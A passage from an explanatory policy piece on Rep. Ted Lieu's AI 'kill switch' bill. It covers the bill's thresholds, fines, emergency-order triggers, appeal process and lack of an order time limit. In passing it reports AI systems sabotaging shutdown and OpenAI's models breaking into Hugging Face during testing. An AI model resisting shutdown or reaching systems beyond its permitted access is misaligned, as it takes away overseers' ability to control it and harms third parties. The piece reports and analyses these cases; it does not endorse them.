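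| Notice | To distributors and organisations that use the system | No | No | To users, where practicable |
| Allowlist, appeal for users or expiry date | No | No | No | No |
| Conditions for return | System must comply with the Act | No | No | No |

The bill would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

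The bill would probably not have helped in most of the cases above. The department could issue an order only after an incident such as sabotage of a shutdown, a loss of control, or unintended behaviour by the system that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. Grok's sexualised images and the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension probably would not have qualified. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's models were undergoing such a test when they broke into Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill.

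Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends in January, but its prospects are uncertain. Senator John Kennedy's separate Senate bill failed in September when Republican senator Rand Paul blocked it, according to Touchberry's *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (2026). Kennedy had sought unanimous consent, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), so a single objection was enough to stop the bill.

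Lieu's bill includes some protection against an excessive order. When writing the rules, the department would have to consider gentler measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one ability or switching users to an earlier version. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, and the department would have five days to decide. No reply would count as a refusal. The company could also go to court. But the request would not suspend the order, so customers could be without the system for a week before the company had an answer, and the bill gives customers no appeal of their own.

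The bill also sets no time limit on orders, so an order could last until the department withdrew it or a court overturned it. Congress could fix this by making each order lapse after, say, 14 days unless the department showed that the danger remained.
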